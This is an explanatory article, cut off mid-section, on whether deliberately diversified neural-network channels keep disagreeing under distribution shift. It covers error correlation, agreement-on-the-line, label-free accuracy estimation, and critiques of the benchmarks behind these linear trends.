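# Whether engineered disagreement between neural networks persists under distribution shift

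## What does it mean for disagreement to persist when the data change?

Systems that must not fail, such as aircraft controls, often have several components that do the same job. If one breaks, another takes over, and if two give different readings, the crew knows something is wrong. Designers now do the same with neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A car may run two or three of them side by side, all looking for pedestrians in the same scene. Each one is a redundant channel, which means it does the same task as the others and can take over for them or check them. A set of trained networks whose outputs a system combines or compares is an ensemble, and each network in it is a member.

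All of this assumes that the channels err on different inputs. That assumption is easiest to check on data similar to the training data, but it matters most on data that differ from them. We need experiments to find out whether it holds there too, but the answer also depends on how we define "holds".

### Why designers make the channels differ

Three copies of one network would give no protection, because identical copies could all fail in the same way, as *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) points out. Software engineers address this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write modules that do the same thing by different designs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) applies the idea to driving, using either different detection networks or different cameras on the same vehicle as the "versions".

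Differences that designers put there on purpose are engineered diversity. They have five main sources.

- **Seed.** Training starts from random parameters, so two runs with different random seeds end in somewhat different networks.
- **Data.** Each channel can learn from its own portion of the examples, or from its own sensor.
- **Architecture.** The internal layout can differ: a convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer relates patches of the image to one another.
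- **Pretraining.** The channels can start from networks that have already learned from different large collections of general data.
- **Training objective.** The quantity that training optimises can differ between channels, and it can even include a direct reward for disagreeing.

Some sources of disagreement separate networks' errors more than others. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers, mostly of nearly equal accuracy, with one standard network. Changing the random seed separated the errors least, followed by changing the training settings, the architecture, the objective and, most of all, the pretraining data. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found it hard to get the correlation between two networks' errors below 0.5, even when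 their training data and architectures differed widely.

### What changes when the data change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of self-driving cars entering new cities in changing weather and clinical models being moved from one hospital to another.

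Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a car whose networks were trained on dry streets might drive into snow, where they should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian. Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. If a hospital lowers its threshold for diagnosing a disease, the same scan could count as healthy last year and diseased now.

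*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, defines subpopulation shift as a test on groups that all occur in the training data, but in different proportions. For example, night driving might make up 2% of the training data but most of a delivery fleet's work. Such a shift does the most harm when the networks have learned a shortcut, a cue that works for the common groups but fails for a rare one. Colour, for instance, may separate a pedestrian from the background by day but hardly at all under street lamps. The boundary with covariate shift is blurred because a group can be so rare in the training data that it is practically new.

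Most experiments on these questions use the same few test sets.

- **CIFAR-10** consists of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cars, and usually serves as the ID data.
- **CIFAR-10.1** is a set of 2,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could; accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.
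- **CIFAR-10C** consists of CIFAR-10 images that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, damaged by computer with noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital artefacts, at five levels of severity.
- **ImageNetV2** repeats the exercise of CIFAR-10.1 for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes; it has 10,000 new images, on which Recht and colleagues measured drops of 11 to 14 points.
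- **Camelyon17** consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. In the split that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes, three hospitals supply the training data and a different one the OOD test. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and Koh and colleagues cite evidence that staining is the main source of variation in data of this sort.

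In all four OOD sets, the images change but the labelling rule is meant to stay the same. The sets therefore provide evidence about covariate shift but little about concept shift.

### Counting the ways two channels can answer

Suppose two channels each give one answer per input, with error rates e₁ and e₂. Their disagreement rate, D, is the share of inputs on which their answers differ, and their agreement rate is 1 − D. Measuring these rates doesn't require knowing the correct answers, which makes disagreement attractive as a warning signal. A car on the road, for example, can compare its channels' answers even though it has no correct answers to check them against.

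Measuring two further rates does require knowing the correct answers. The joint failure rate, J, is the share of inputs on which both channels are wrong. The undetected joint failure rate, U, counts only those inputs on which both give the *same* wrong answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error.

These quantities are tied together. When two channels disagree, there are only two possibilities. Either exactly one of them is wrong, or both are wrong in different ways. The sum e₁ + e₂ counts every joint failure twice, so the share of inputs on which exactly one channel is wrong is e₁ + e₂ − 2J. The share on which both are wrong in different ways is J − U. Adding the two gives

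**D = e₁ + e₂ − J − U**

This identity holds for any two classifiers on any data, shifted or not, and it limits what disagreement can reveal. When errors rise after a shift, disagreement rises by the same amount only if J + U stays constant. Any growth in joint failure is subtracted from the rise in disagreement.

Pure concept shift is the extreme case. The inputs are unchanged, so the networks give the same answers as before and D cannot change, however many of those answers are now wrong. The whole increase in error goes into J + U.

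The identity also shows why the number of classes matters. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so U equals J and every joint failure goes undetected. With more classes, different values of J and U can produce the same disagreement rate. If each channel errs on 20% of inputs and they disagree on 24%, then J + U is 16%. That could mean 8% joint failures, all undetected, or 16% joint failures, all detected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) studies pairs drawn from 38 language models, using the questions that at least one model of a pair gets wrong. It factors the rate of identical wrong answers into how often both models are wrong and how often they choose the same answer when both are wrong. The paper separates these factors because a second model that repeats the first one's errors adds nominal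 redundancy but no further protection.

Nagao and Machida use the same counts to evaluate the combined system. For classifiers, "coverage" is the share of inputs on which at least one channel is right, which is 1 − J for two channels, and "certainty" is the share on which all of them are right. They extend both measures to object detection, where one image holds many objects. Coverage is an upper limit on the accuracy of any rule for combining the channels, because voting cannot recover an answer that no channel gave.

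### Error correlation and error consistency

A high joint failure rate need not mean that the channels share a weakness. Two channels that fail independently, with error rates e₁ and e₂, will still fail together on a share e₁ × e₂ of inputs, and that share grows quickly as errors become more common. Error correlation measures how much more often they fail together than they would by chance. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define it by marking each answer 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlating the two channels' marks.

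A closely related measure, error consistency, comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether networks and people find the same pictures hard. They start from the observed overlap, the share of inputs on which both channels are right or both are wrong. From this they subtract the overlap that independent channels with the same accuracies a₁ and a₂ would reach, and they divide by the room left above chance:

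**κ = (observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)**, where chance overlap = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

κ is 0 when the networks' errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same inputs. Correcting for chance overlap matters a great deal for accurate networks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that two independent observers with 95% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items, so a high raw overlap mostly reflects their accuracy.

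When the two accuracies are equal, κ equals the ordinary correlation between the marks. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret it as the share of inputs on which one channel copies the other's result, right or wrong. A κ of 0.25 would mean that the second channel copied the first on a quarter of the inputs and was right or wrong independently on the rest. This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. The gap in accuracy then caps κ, so a strong channel paired with a weak one can look independent just because one of them makes few errors.

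Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer each channel gives, so two channels that give different wrong answers count as consistent, even though comparing their answers would have caught the error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chance-adjusted measure that treats different wrong answers as disagreement. This measure reduces to error consistency when there are two classes and each model's single answer is used in place of its probabilities.

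### A worked example

Suppose two channels classify tissue patches as tumour or no tumour. On in-distribution data, each is wrong on 5% of patches and they disagree on 8%. With two classes, the identity becomes D = e₁ + e₂ − 2J, where D is the disagreement rate, e₁ and e₂ are the channels' error rates, and J is the rate at which both are wrong. This gives 8 = 10 − 2J, so both are wrong on 1% of patches. On slides from a new hospital, each is wrong on 20% and they disagree on 24%. This gives 24 = 40 − 2J, so both are wrong on 8%.

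The last column of the table gives, for comparison, two channels that also err on 20% of the new slides but do so independently.

| | Old hospitals (ID) | New hospital (OOD) | New hospital, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each channel | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Disagreement | 8% | 24% | 32% |
| Joint failure (all undetected) | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| Error correlation (κ) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
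| Disagreement per unit of error | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The correlations follow from the formula for κ. On ID data the observed overlap is 92% and the overlap expected by chance is 90.5%, so κ is 1.5 / 9.5, or about 0.16. On the new slides the overlaps are 76% and 68%, so κ is 8 / 32, or 0.25.

Disagreement has tripled, and joint failure has grown eightfold. Whether the engineered disagreement persisted depends on which of three questions one is asking.

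**Does raw disagreement grow?** It does here, from 8% to 24%. For an alarm this may be all that matters, since a monitor tracking the disagreement rate would detect the jump. But the jump is a poor guide to how much harm the shift has done, and comparing the channels gives no warning on the patches that most need one, where both give the same wrong answer. Before the shift, at least one channel is wrong on 9% of patches, and the comparison misses one in nine of those. Afterwards, at least one is wrong on 32%, and the comparison misses one in four.

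On the new slides, error has quadrupled but disagreement has only tripled. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define the disagreement-error ratio as the average disagreement between members divided by their average error rate. They prove that this ratio governs how much a majority vote can help, under a mild condition that rules out ensembles in which narrow majorities are too often wrong. With two classes, the vote reduces the average member's error rate by at least a fraction equal to the ratio minus one. If every pair in a large ensemble behaved like the two channels here, the vote would cut error by at least 60% on the old slides, leaving at most 2%. On the new slides, the guaranteed cut would be only 20%, and the vote could be wrong on as many as 16%.

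This ratio can fall without a loss of diversity, though, because both channels err on the same slide more often by chance when errors are common. Had the error correlation stayed at 0.16, the channels would have disagreed on about 27% of the new slides and the ratio would still have dropped to about 1.35. More than half of the fall from 1.6 to 1.2 therefore comes from the higher error rate alone. To hold the ratio at 1.6, the error correlation would have had to fall to zero, as the last column shows. Keeping disagreement proportional to error is a very demanding standard, but it is the one that bears on whether disagreement can serve as a proxy for error. That question has become pressing since Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks often falls in step with accuracy.

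The channels still often fail on different inputs, but their errors overlap more on the new slides than on the old ones. When the first channel was wrong on an old slide, the second was also wrong one time in five; on the new slides, it is wrong two times in five. The correlation between their errors has risen from 0.16 to 0.25. This sense of "persist" is the closest to what the designer wanted, which was for one channel to be right when the other is wrong. The correlation alone does not show why the errors coincide. The channels may share a flaw, or the new slides may include patches that are hard for every channel.

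Correlation is a better guide than the ratio of joint failures to the chance rate when a shift changes the error rate. Joint failure was four times the chance rate on the old slides (1% against 0.25%) and is only twice the chance rate on the new ones (8% against 4%), so the ratio alone would suggest that the channels had become more independent. But the highest possible ratio falls as errors become more common, from 20 at a 5% error rate to 5 at a 20% error rate. Correlation accounts for this by comparing the excess of joint failures over chance with the largest excess possible.

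Both 0.16 and 0.25 are low compared with values measured on real networks. Geirhos and colleagues tested standard networks on line drawings and found values as high as 0.793, even though the two networks in that pair came from different families and had 18 and 121 layers. Real pairs may therefore start with much less independence to lose when the data change.

A change as small as the one in the example is also hard to establish. Klein and colleagues simulated the measurement and found that even with 400 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2, more than twice the difference between 0.16 and 0.25. The problem is worse when the channels are accurate, because there are fewer errors to compare. On a test set the size of CIFAR-10.1, a joint failure rate of 1% is 20 images, and five more would raise the correlation from 0.16 to 0.21 if the error rates stayed the same. This is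 less of a problem on Camelyon17, whose ID test set has 33,560 patches, so a 1% joint failure rate is more than 300 patches.

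## Does agreement fall in step with accuracy?

In the worked example, which used invented figures, error quadrupled on the new hospital's slides while disagreement only tripled. In real networks, the relationship between error and disagreement is surprisingly regular, and the first sign of it came from measurements of accuracy alone.

### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on ID and OOD data. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers, and older methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The paper plots each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, and on many shifts the points form an almost perfect straight line.

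The line is straightest on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the number of standard deviations above the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the error rate, covers about ten times the distance of a rise from 60% to 61%.

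R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNetV2. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. Older theory did not predict this, because it only limits the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. When the two distributions are far apart, that limit is so loose that almost any OOD accuracy would satisfy it.

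Where the line holds, two channels with equal ID accuracy will have nearly equal accuracy after the shift, even if one is a transformer and the other a convolutional network. Someone designing redundant channels therefore can't count on an unusual architecture to keep one channel accurate when the other fails. But two channels that are each right on 88% of inputs can still be wrong on different ones, and their accuracy doesn't show whether they are.

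The line also has exceptions. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. On Camelyon17, the tumour data from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs from new locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

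### Agreement follows the same line

Baek and colleagues made the same kind of plot for agreement. Each point is now a pair of networks, with its agreement rate on ID data on one axis and its agreement rate on OOD data on the other. They used hundreds of neural networks, most of them from Miller's collection, and more than 20 shifts. They report three regularities:

- When ID and OOD accuracy follow a strong line (R² of at least 0.95), ID and OOD agreement do too.
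- In those cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracy line is weak (R² of at most 0.75), the agreement line is weak as well.

The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 are only convenient labels. Across the full set of shifts, the two lines gradually come closer together as R² rises.

The table gives their fits for six shifts. CIFAR-10.2 is another attempt to recreate CIFAR-10 with new images. fMoW consists of satellite images, and its OOD images come from later years than its training data.

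| Shift | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
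| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

To test whether the slopes for agreement and accuracy match, Baek and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of ten networks for each shift with a strong linear correlation and compared the two slopes within each subset. The difference was statistically significant only on CIFAR-10.2.

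Agreement does not have to track accuracy this way. Two networks that each err on 12% of inputs could disagree on anything from 0% to 24% of them, depending on how their errors overlap. Pairs of bad networks followed the line as well as pairs of good ones. Good networks might follow it simply because they are close to perfect, and agreement with a perfect network is the same thing as accuracy, but that would not explain the bad pairs.

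The matching slopes seem to be specific to neural networks. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the accuracies of many kinds of models fell on one line, but their agreement rates did not. Pairs of random forests and pairs of linear models, for example, gave agreement lines whose slopes and intercepts differed from those of the accuracy line. Random feature models, which fit a simple classifier on features that are not learned from labels, were a partial exception. They came close to matching on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

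Pairs of neural networks fell on the line whether they had different architectures or were checkpoints of one network, saved at different points in a single training run. So on these shifts, a pair's OOD disagreement depends mainly on its ID disagreement and on the shift itself, and much less on how the designer made the networks differ.

With the CIFAR-10.1 fit, a pair that disagrees on 4% of ID inputs should disagree on about 10% of OOD inputs, and a pair that disagrees on 12% should disagree on about 21%. The more diverse pair would still disagree more often after the shift, but about twice as often as the other pair instead of three times. Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch, so this may not hold for channels fine-tuned from one foundation model, a large model with broad general training.

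### Estimating accuracy without labels

Measuring agreement takes no labels, so if the agreement line matches the accuracy line, we can use it in place of the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues used this to build two estimators of OOD accuracy. In the formulas below, Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to the probit scale and Φ converts it back.

The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ID data.
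2. Measure the agreement rate of every pair of networks, once on ID inputs and once on unlabelled OOD inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line through the pairs. Call its slope a and its intercept b.
4. Use that line as if it were the accuracy line: **estimated OOD accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)**.

Suppose two CIFAR-10 classifiers are each wrong on 5% of ID inputs and disagree on 8%, like the channels in the worked example. Their accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 converts this to 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or 88.6%. The accuracy line, which can't be drawn without OOD labels, gives 87.9%. The agreement line needs no OOD labels, and its estimate is within a percentage point of the accuracy line's.

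The same agreement line predicts how often the pair will disagree. Agreement of 92% before the shift is 1.405 on the probit scale. The line maps this to 0.999, or 84.1% agreement after the shift, so disagreement should double from 8% to about 16%.

Error grows from 5% to about 12%, faster than disagreement, even though both lines hold almost perfectly. The identity D = e₁ + e₂ − J − U implies that the sum of the joint failure rate (J) and the undetected joint failure rate (U) quadruples, from 2% to about 8%. Disagreement per unit of error falls from 1.6 to 1.3. "In step" describes two lines on the probit scale, so joint failures can still grow much faster than the disagreement that should reveal them.

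The change in error correlation depends on whether the networks choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.25 if they always do, and from 0.37 to 0.65 if they never do. It could even fall if their joint errors used to differ and became identical. Agreement rates alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

ALine-S uses agreement only to find the line. ALine-D also uses the OOD agreement of each particular pair. Suppose the accuracy line and the agreement line share the same a and b. Averaging the accuracy equations of two networks and subtracting the agreement equation of the pair cancels b and leaves

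**average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + a × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)**

with every rate on the probit scale. Everything on the right can be measured without OOD labels. The left side contains two unknowns, the OOD accuracies of the two networks. Each pair supplies one such equation, so three networks give three equations for three unknowns, and 100 networks give 4,950 equations for 100 unknowns. ALine-D finds the accuracies that fit all of them best, by least squares.

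The two estimators give the same answer for a pair that lies exactly on the line. But suppose the two classifiers above agree on only 82% of the new images instead of the expected 84.1%. If there were many other pairs, the ALine-S estimate would barely change from 88.6%, while the equation for this pair would give 86.9%.

A system with only two channels doesn't have enough networks for ALine-D, but saved checkpoints can serve as the additional networks. When Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to checkpoints from a single training run, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

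### How large are the errors?

The next table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for the full collections of networks, with two other methods for comparison. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence level so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the network's ID accuracy, then uses the share of OOD inputs above that level as its estimate of OOD accuracy. The last column uses the rate at which two networks agree on OOD data as the estimate of their accuracy.

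| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

Raw agreement is a poor estimate of accuracy on every dataset, so the linear correction matters. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the linear relationship doesn't hold, ALine-D is off by about five points, which is still better than the other methods in the table.

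Baek and colleagues think the main advantage of their method is that a user can check in advance whether it will work. Under their rule, the user trusts the estimates if the agreement points form a straight line and rejects them if the points scatter. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement points fit a line almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), but this line differs from the accuracy line. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line predicts 83.6%. The user would need labels to detect this difference, although checking that the points form a line requires none.

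The mismatch also tends to make accuracy estimates too high. Baek and colleagues published fits for six shifts with strong lines (the four in the table and two CIFAR-10 corruptions, fog and snow). On all six, the agreement line lies above the accuracy line for any network with ID accuracy above about 62%. For these networks, estimates read off the agreement lines would be too high by less than a point on CIFAR-10.1 and by four points on CIFAR-10.2.

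### Agreement on a wider range of shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of such methods. It tested ten ways of predicting OOD performance on 29 datasets, with 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods output a score rather than an accuracy, so the benchmark measured how well each one ranks the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right, 0 means it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 means it is exactly backwards.

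The table shows a selection of results for the agreement-on-the-line method, with ATC for comparison.

| Dataset | What changes | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New collection of images | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10C | Artificial damage | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| RxRx1 | Experimental batch of cell images | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual viewpoints | 0.973 | 0.794 |
| fMoW | Year and region | 0.859 | 0.964 |
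| CivilComments | Groups mentioned in online comments | 0.818 | 0.806 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.473 | 0.219 |
| ImageNet-A | Images chosen because a strong model failed on them | 0.197 | 0.503 |
| CelebA | Sex of the person pictured | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert | Patient group | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 |

Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if its rank correlation exceeds 0.7. By that standard, agreement is effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any of the other nine methods. These datasets include many natural shifts as well as artificial damage.

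Ranking networks is an easier test than estimating their accuracy, though. If the fitted slope is positive, ALine-S puts networks in the same order as their ID accuracy does. So wherever accuracy-on-the-line holds, one could rank the networks just as well without any OOD data.

On Camelyon17 and CheXpert, the predicted order is closer to backwards than to random, so someone who used it to choose a model would tend to pick a bad one. Two of the other methods exceeded 0.7 on Camelyon17, so at least some of the information needed to rank those models was available. One of the two compares the mix of labels a model predicts on the new data with the true mix in the validation data.

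CelebA, CheXpert and Waterbirds all involve subpopulation shift, and Yu and colleagues tested networks on a group from each dataset for which a shortcut fails. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the test uses blond men, whom the networks tend to label "not blond" with high confidence. To check whether small groups alone were the problem, Yu and colleagues also split PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by the kind of object shown. Those groups have no such shortcut, and agreement ranked the models fairly well in all of them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

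The method can fail when all the networks share a shortcut. If two networks choose between two labels and each is wrong on 90% of a group, they can disagree on at most 20% of it, so they must agree on at least 80%. An estimator that treats high agreement as high accuracy will greatly overestimate their accuracy on that group.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimators based on agreement or confidence rely entirely on the model being evaluated, which makes them unreliable when the shift biases its predictions. This isn't quite true of agreement, which also draws on other networks, but those networks may well share the bias if they learned from the same data. The paper instead adds outside guidance from a foundation model that copes well with many kinds of data.

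### Adapting the networks restores the line

Another approach, test-time adaptation, changes the networks themselves, adjusting them to the new data during use without labels. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using averages recorded during training. The simplest adaptation method recomputes those averages on the new inputs. Another method, TENT, also tunes the layers to make the network's predictions more confident.

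These methods are designed to raise accuracy. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested seven of them on nine shifts and found that they also strengthen the accuracy and agreement lines, even where the linear fit had been weak. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R² of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97.

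Once the lines were restored, the estimates also became useful. The table shows ALine-D's average error, in percentage points, before and after adaptation with TENT.

| Shift | Networks' own error rate, before → after | Error of the ALine-D estimate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C, all corruptions | 31.4% → 15.4% | 5.87 → 0.77 |
| Camelyon17 | 34.1% → 14.4% | 13.46 → 2.27 |
| ImageNet-C (damaged ImageNet images) | 80.4% → 56.6% | 5.95 → 4.57 |
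| iWildCam | 50.3% → 47.4% | 2.82 → 2.96 |

The gains are large on CIFAR-10C and Camelyon17, small on ImageNet-C and absent on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, the baseline, ALine-D, was off by 13.5 points here but by only 5.5 in Baek's experiments, which used a different collection of networks. Where the line fails, the size of the error seems to depend heavily on which networks are used.

On ImageNet images with one type of noise, adapted networks still lost about 40 points of accuracy, but their ID and OOD accuracies fell close to a straight line. Adaptation therefore didn't produce this line simply by closing the gap between ID and OOD accuracy, which would have put all the networks near the diagonal.

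Kim and colleagues trace the effect to the networks' internal representation of the images. Miller and colleagues had shown, for a simple mathematical model, that accuracy follows an exact line if a shift changes only the scale of the data. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the representations of clean and noisy CIFAR-10 images, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two patterns point the same way. Adapting the normalisation layers raised the similarity of the class averages from 0.69 to 0.99, and that of the spread around them from 0.75 to 0.97. After adaptation, the noise changed little except the scale of the representations.

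The effect is strongest for networks with batch normalisation layers, whose stored averages are easy to replace. A method that adjusts only the final layer left the R² of the agreement line at 0.46. Adaptation also needs a batch of new inputs, which a car doesn't yet have when it first drives in snow.

Redundant channels benefit because their accuracy falls less and becomes easier to predict, but stronger lines don't make their errors more independent. All the channels adapt to the same stream of inputs, which may make their errors more correlated. A designer would have to measure joint failures separately to find out.

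### Does the line come from the choice of benchmarks?

Several research groups think the lines are so common because of which networks and test sets researchers have chosen, rather than because they are a general fact about neural networks with a few exceptions.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of one architecture, trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, longer retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

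Teney and colleagues suggest that earlier studies could have missed such patterns by training every network to its best ID accuracy, which excludes networks with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. To demonstrate this, they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all the seeds together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of classifiers with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, like the one an earlier large study had reported.

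The inverse trend was hard to see in ordinary networks and became obvious only when Teney and colleagues trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. Accuracy-on-the-line and agreement-on-the-line were observed in networks that mostly had the same training objective. Networks deliberately trained to differ are among the most likely to deviate from those linear trends.

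Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, looked at the training data instead. They used satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label, and gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption. Across more than 400 networks, they found a clear split:

- Networks that memorised the corrupted labels completely showed a negative relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.
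- Networks trained on clean labels showed a positive one.
- Networks that stopped short of memorising the corrupted labels also showed a positive one, though it was weaker.

A network memorises wrong labels by giving weight to details unrelated to the task. This does little harm on ID data, but a shift that changes those details can change the network's answer. In a simulation with simple linear models and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that a larger training set raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. A 50% corruption rate is extreme, though, and in a simpler experiment with coloured digits, the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy stayed positive when there was little label noise. Their result shows that this relationship can reverse, but it is weaker evidence that it often does so in practice.

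Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize the test sets most directly, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks don't contain the shifts they are supposed to test, in which a shortcut stops working. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem with a network that sees cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. If the OOD test also shows cows on grass, relying on the grass does no harm, and the networks that do best on ID data will do best there too. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* says that in a proper test, the shortcut must reverse or become much weaker in the OOD data. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show a strong positive linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.

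On this view, a strong line shows that the benchmark's shift left the shortcuts largely intact. That would explain why agreement tracks accuracy so well on new collections of ordinary photographs and so badly on CelebA. The line can still be useful, because plenty of real shifts, such as fog, may also leave shortcuts intact. But a designer cannot assume that a new shift will do so.

A strong linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy may hide groups of examples that don't follow it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which networks with higher ID accuracy do worse. They trained thousands of models, looked for examples that the best ID models got wrong, and separated out those that were simply hard to classify, according to MIT's *Why it's critical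 to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The subsets they found sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

The existence of such subsets proves little, because a search for examples that break a trend is bound to find some. Their size is stronger evidence, as is the finding that the examples in a subset tend to share a recognisable theme. If half of a test set can go against the overall trend without changing it, then the trend line describes an average. An agreement rate taken over all inputs is also an average, so a pair of channels could follow the line closely and still fail together on one type of patient.

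The dispute also bears on the label-free check that Baek and colleagues recommend, which works when the agreement points scatter. The check would not help if agreement rose along one clean line while accuracy fell along another, because the agreement plot would look normal. The estimates would then rank the networks in roughly the reverse of their true order, as they did on Camelyon17 and CheXpert.

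## Why should agreement follow accuracy at all?

The matching lines that Baek and colleagues measured in 2022 need an explanation because agreement compares networks only with each other, not with the right answers. The explanation matters for redundant channels because if agreement follows accuracy only when the networks resemble each other to a certain degree, making them differ on purpose may break the pattern.

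### When disagreement equals error

The first explanation concerns a simpler pattern, in which two networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate samples of the same data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021) that it nearly holds even when the networks share their training data and differ only in the random seed. The table shows their averages for a standard convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

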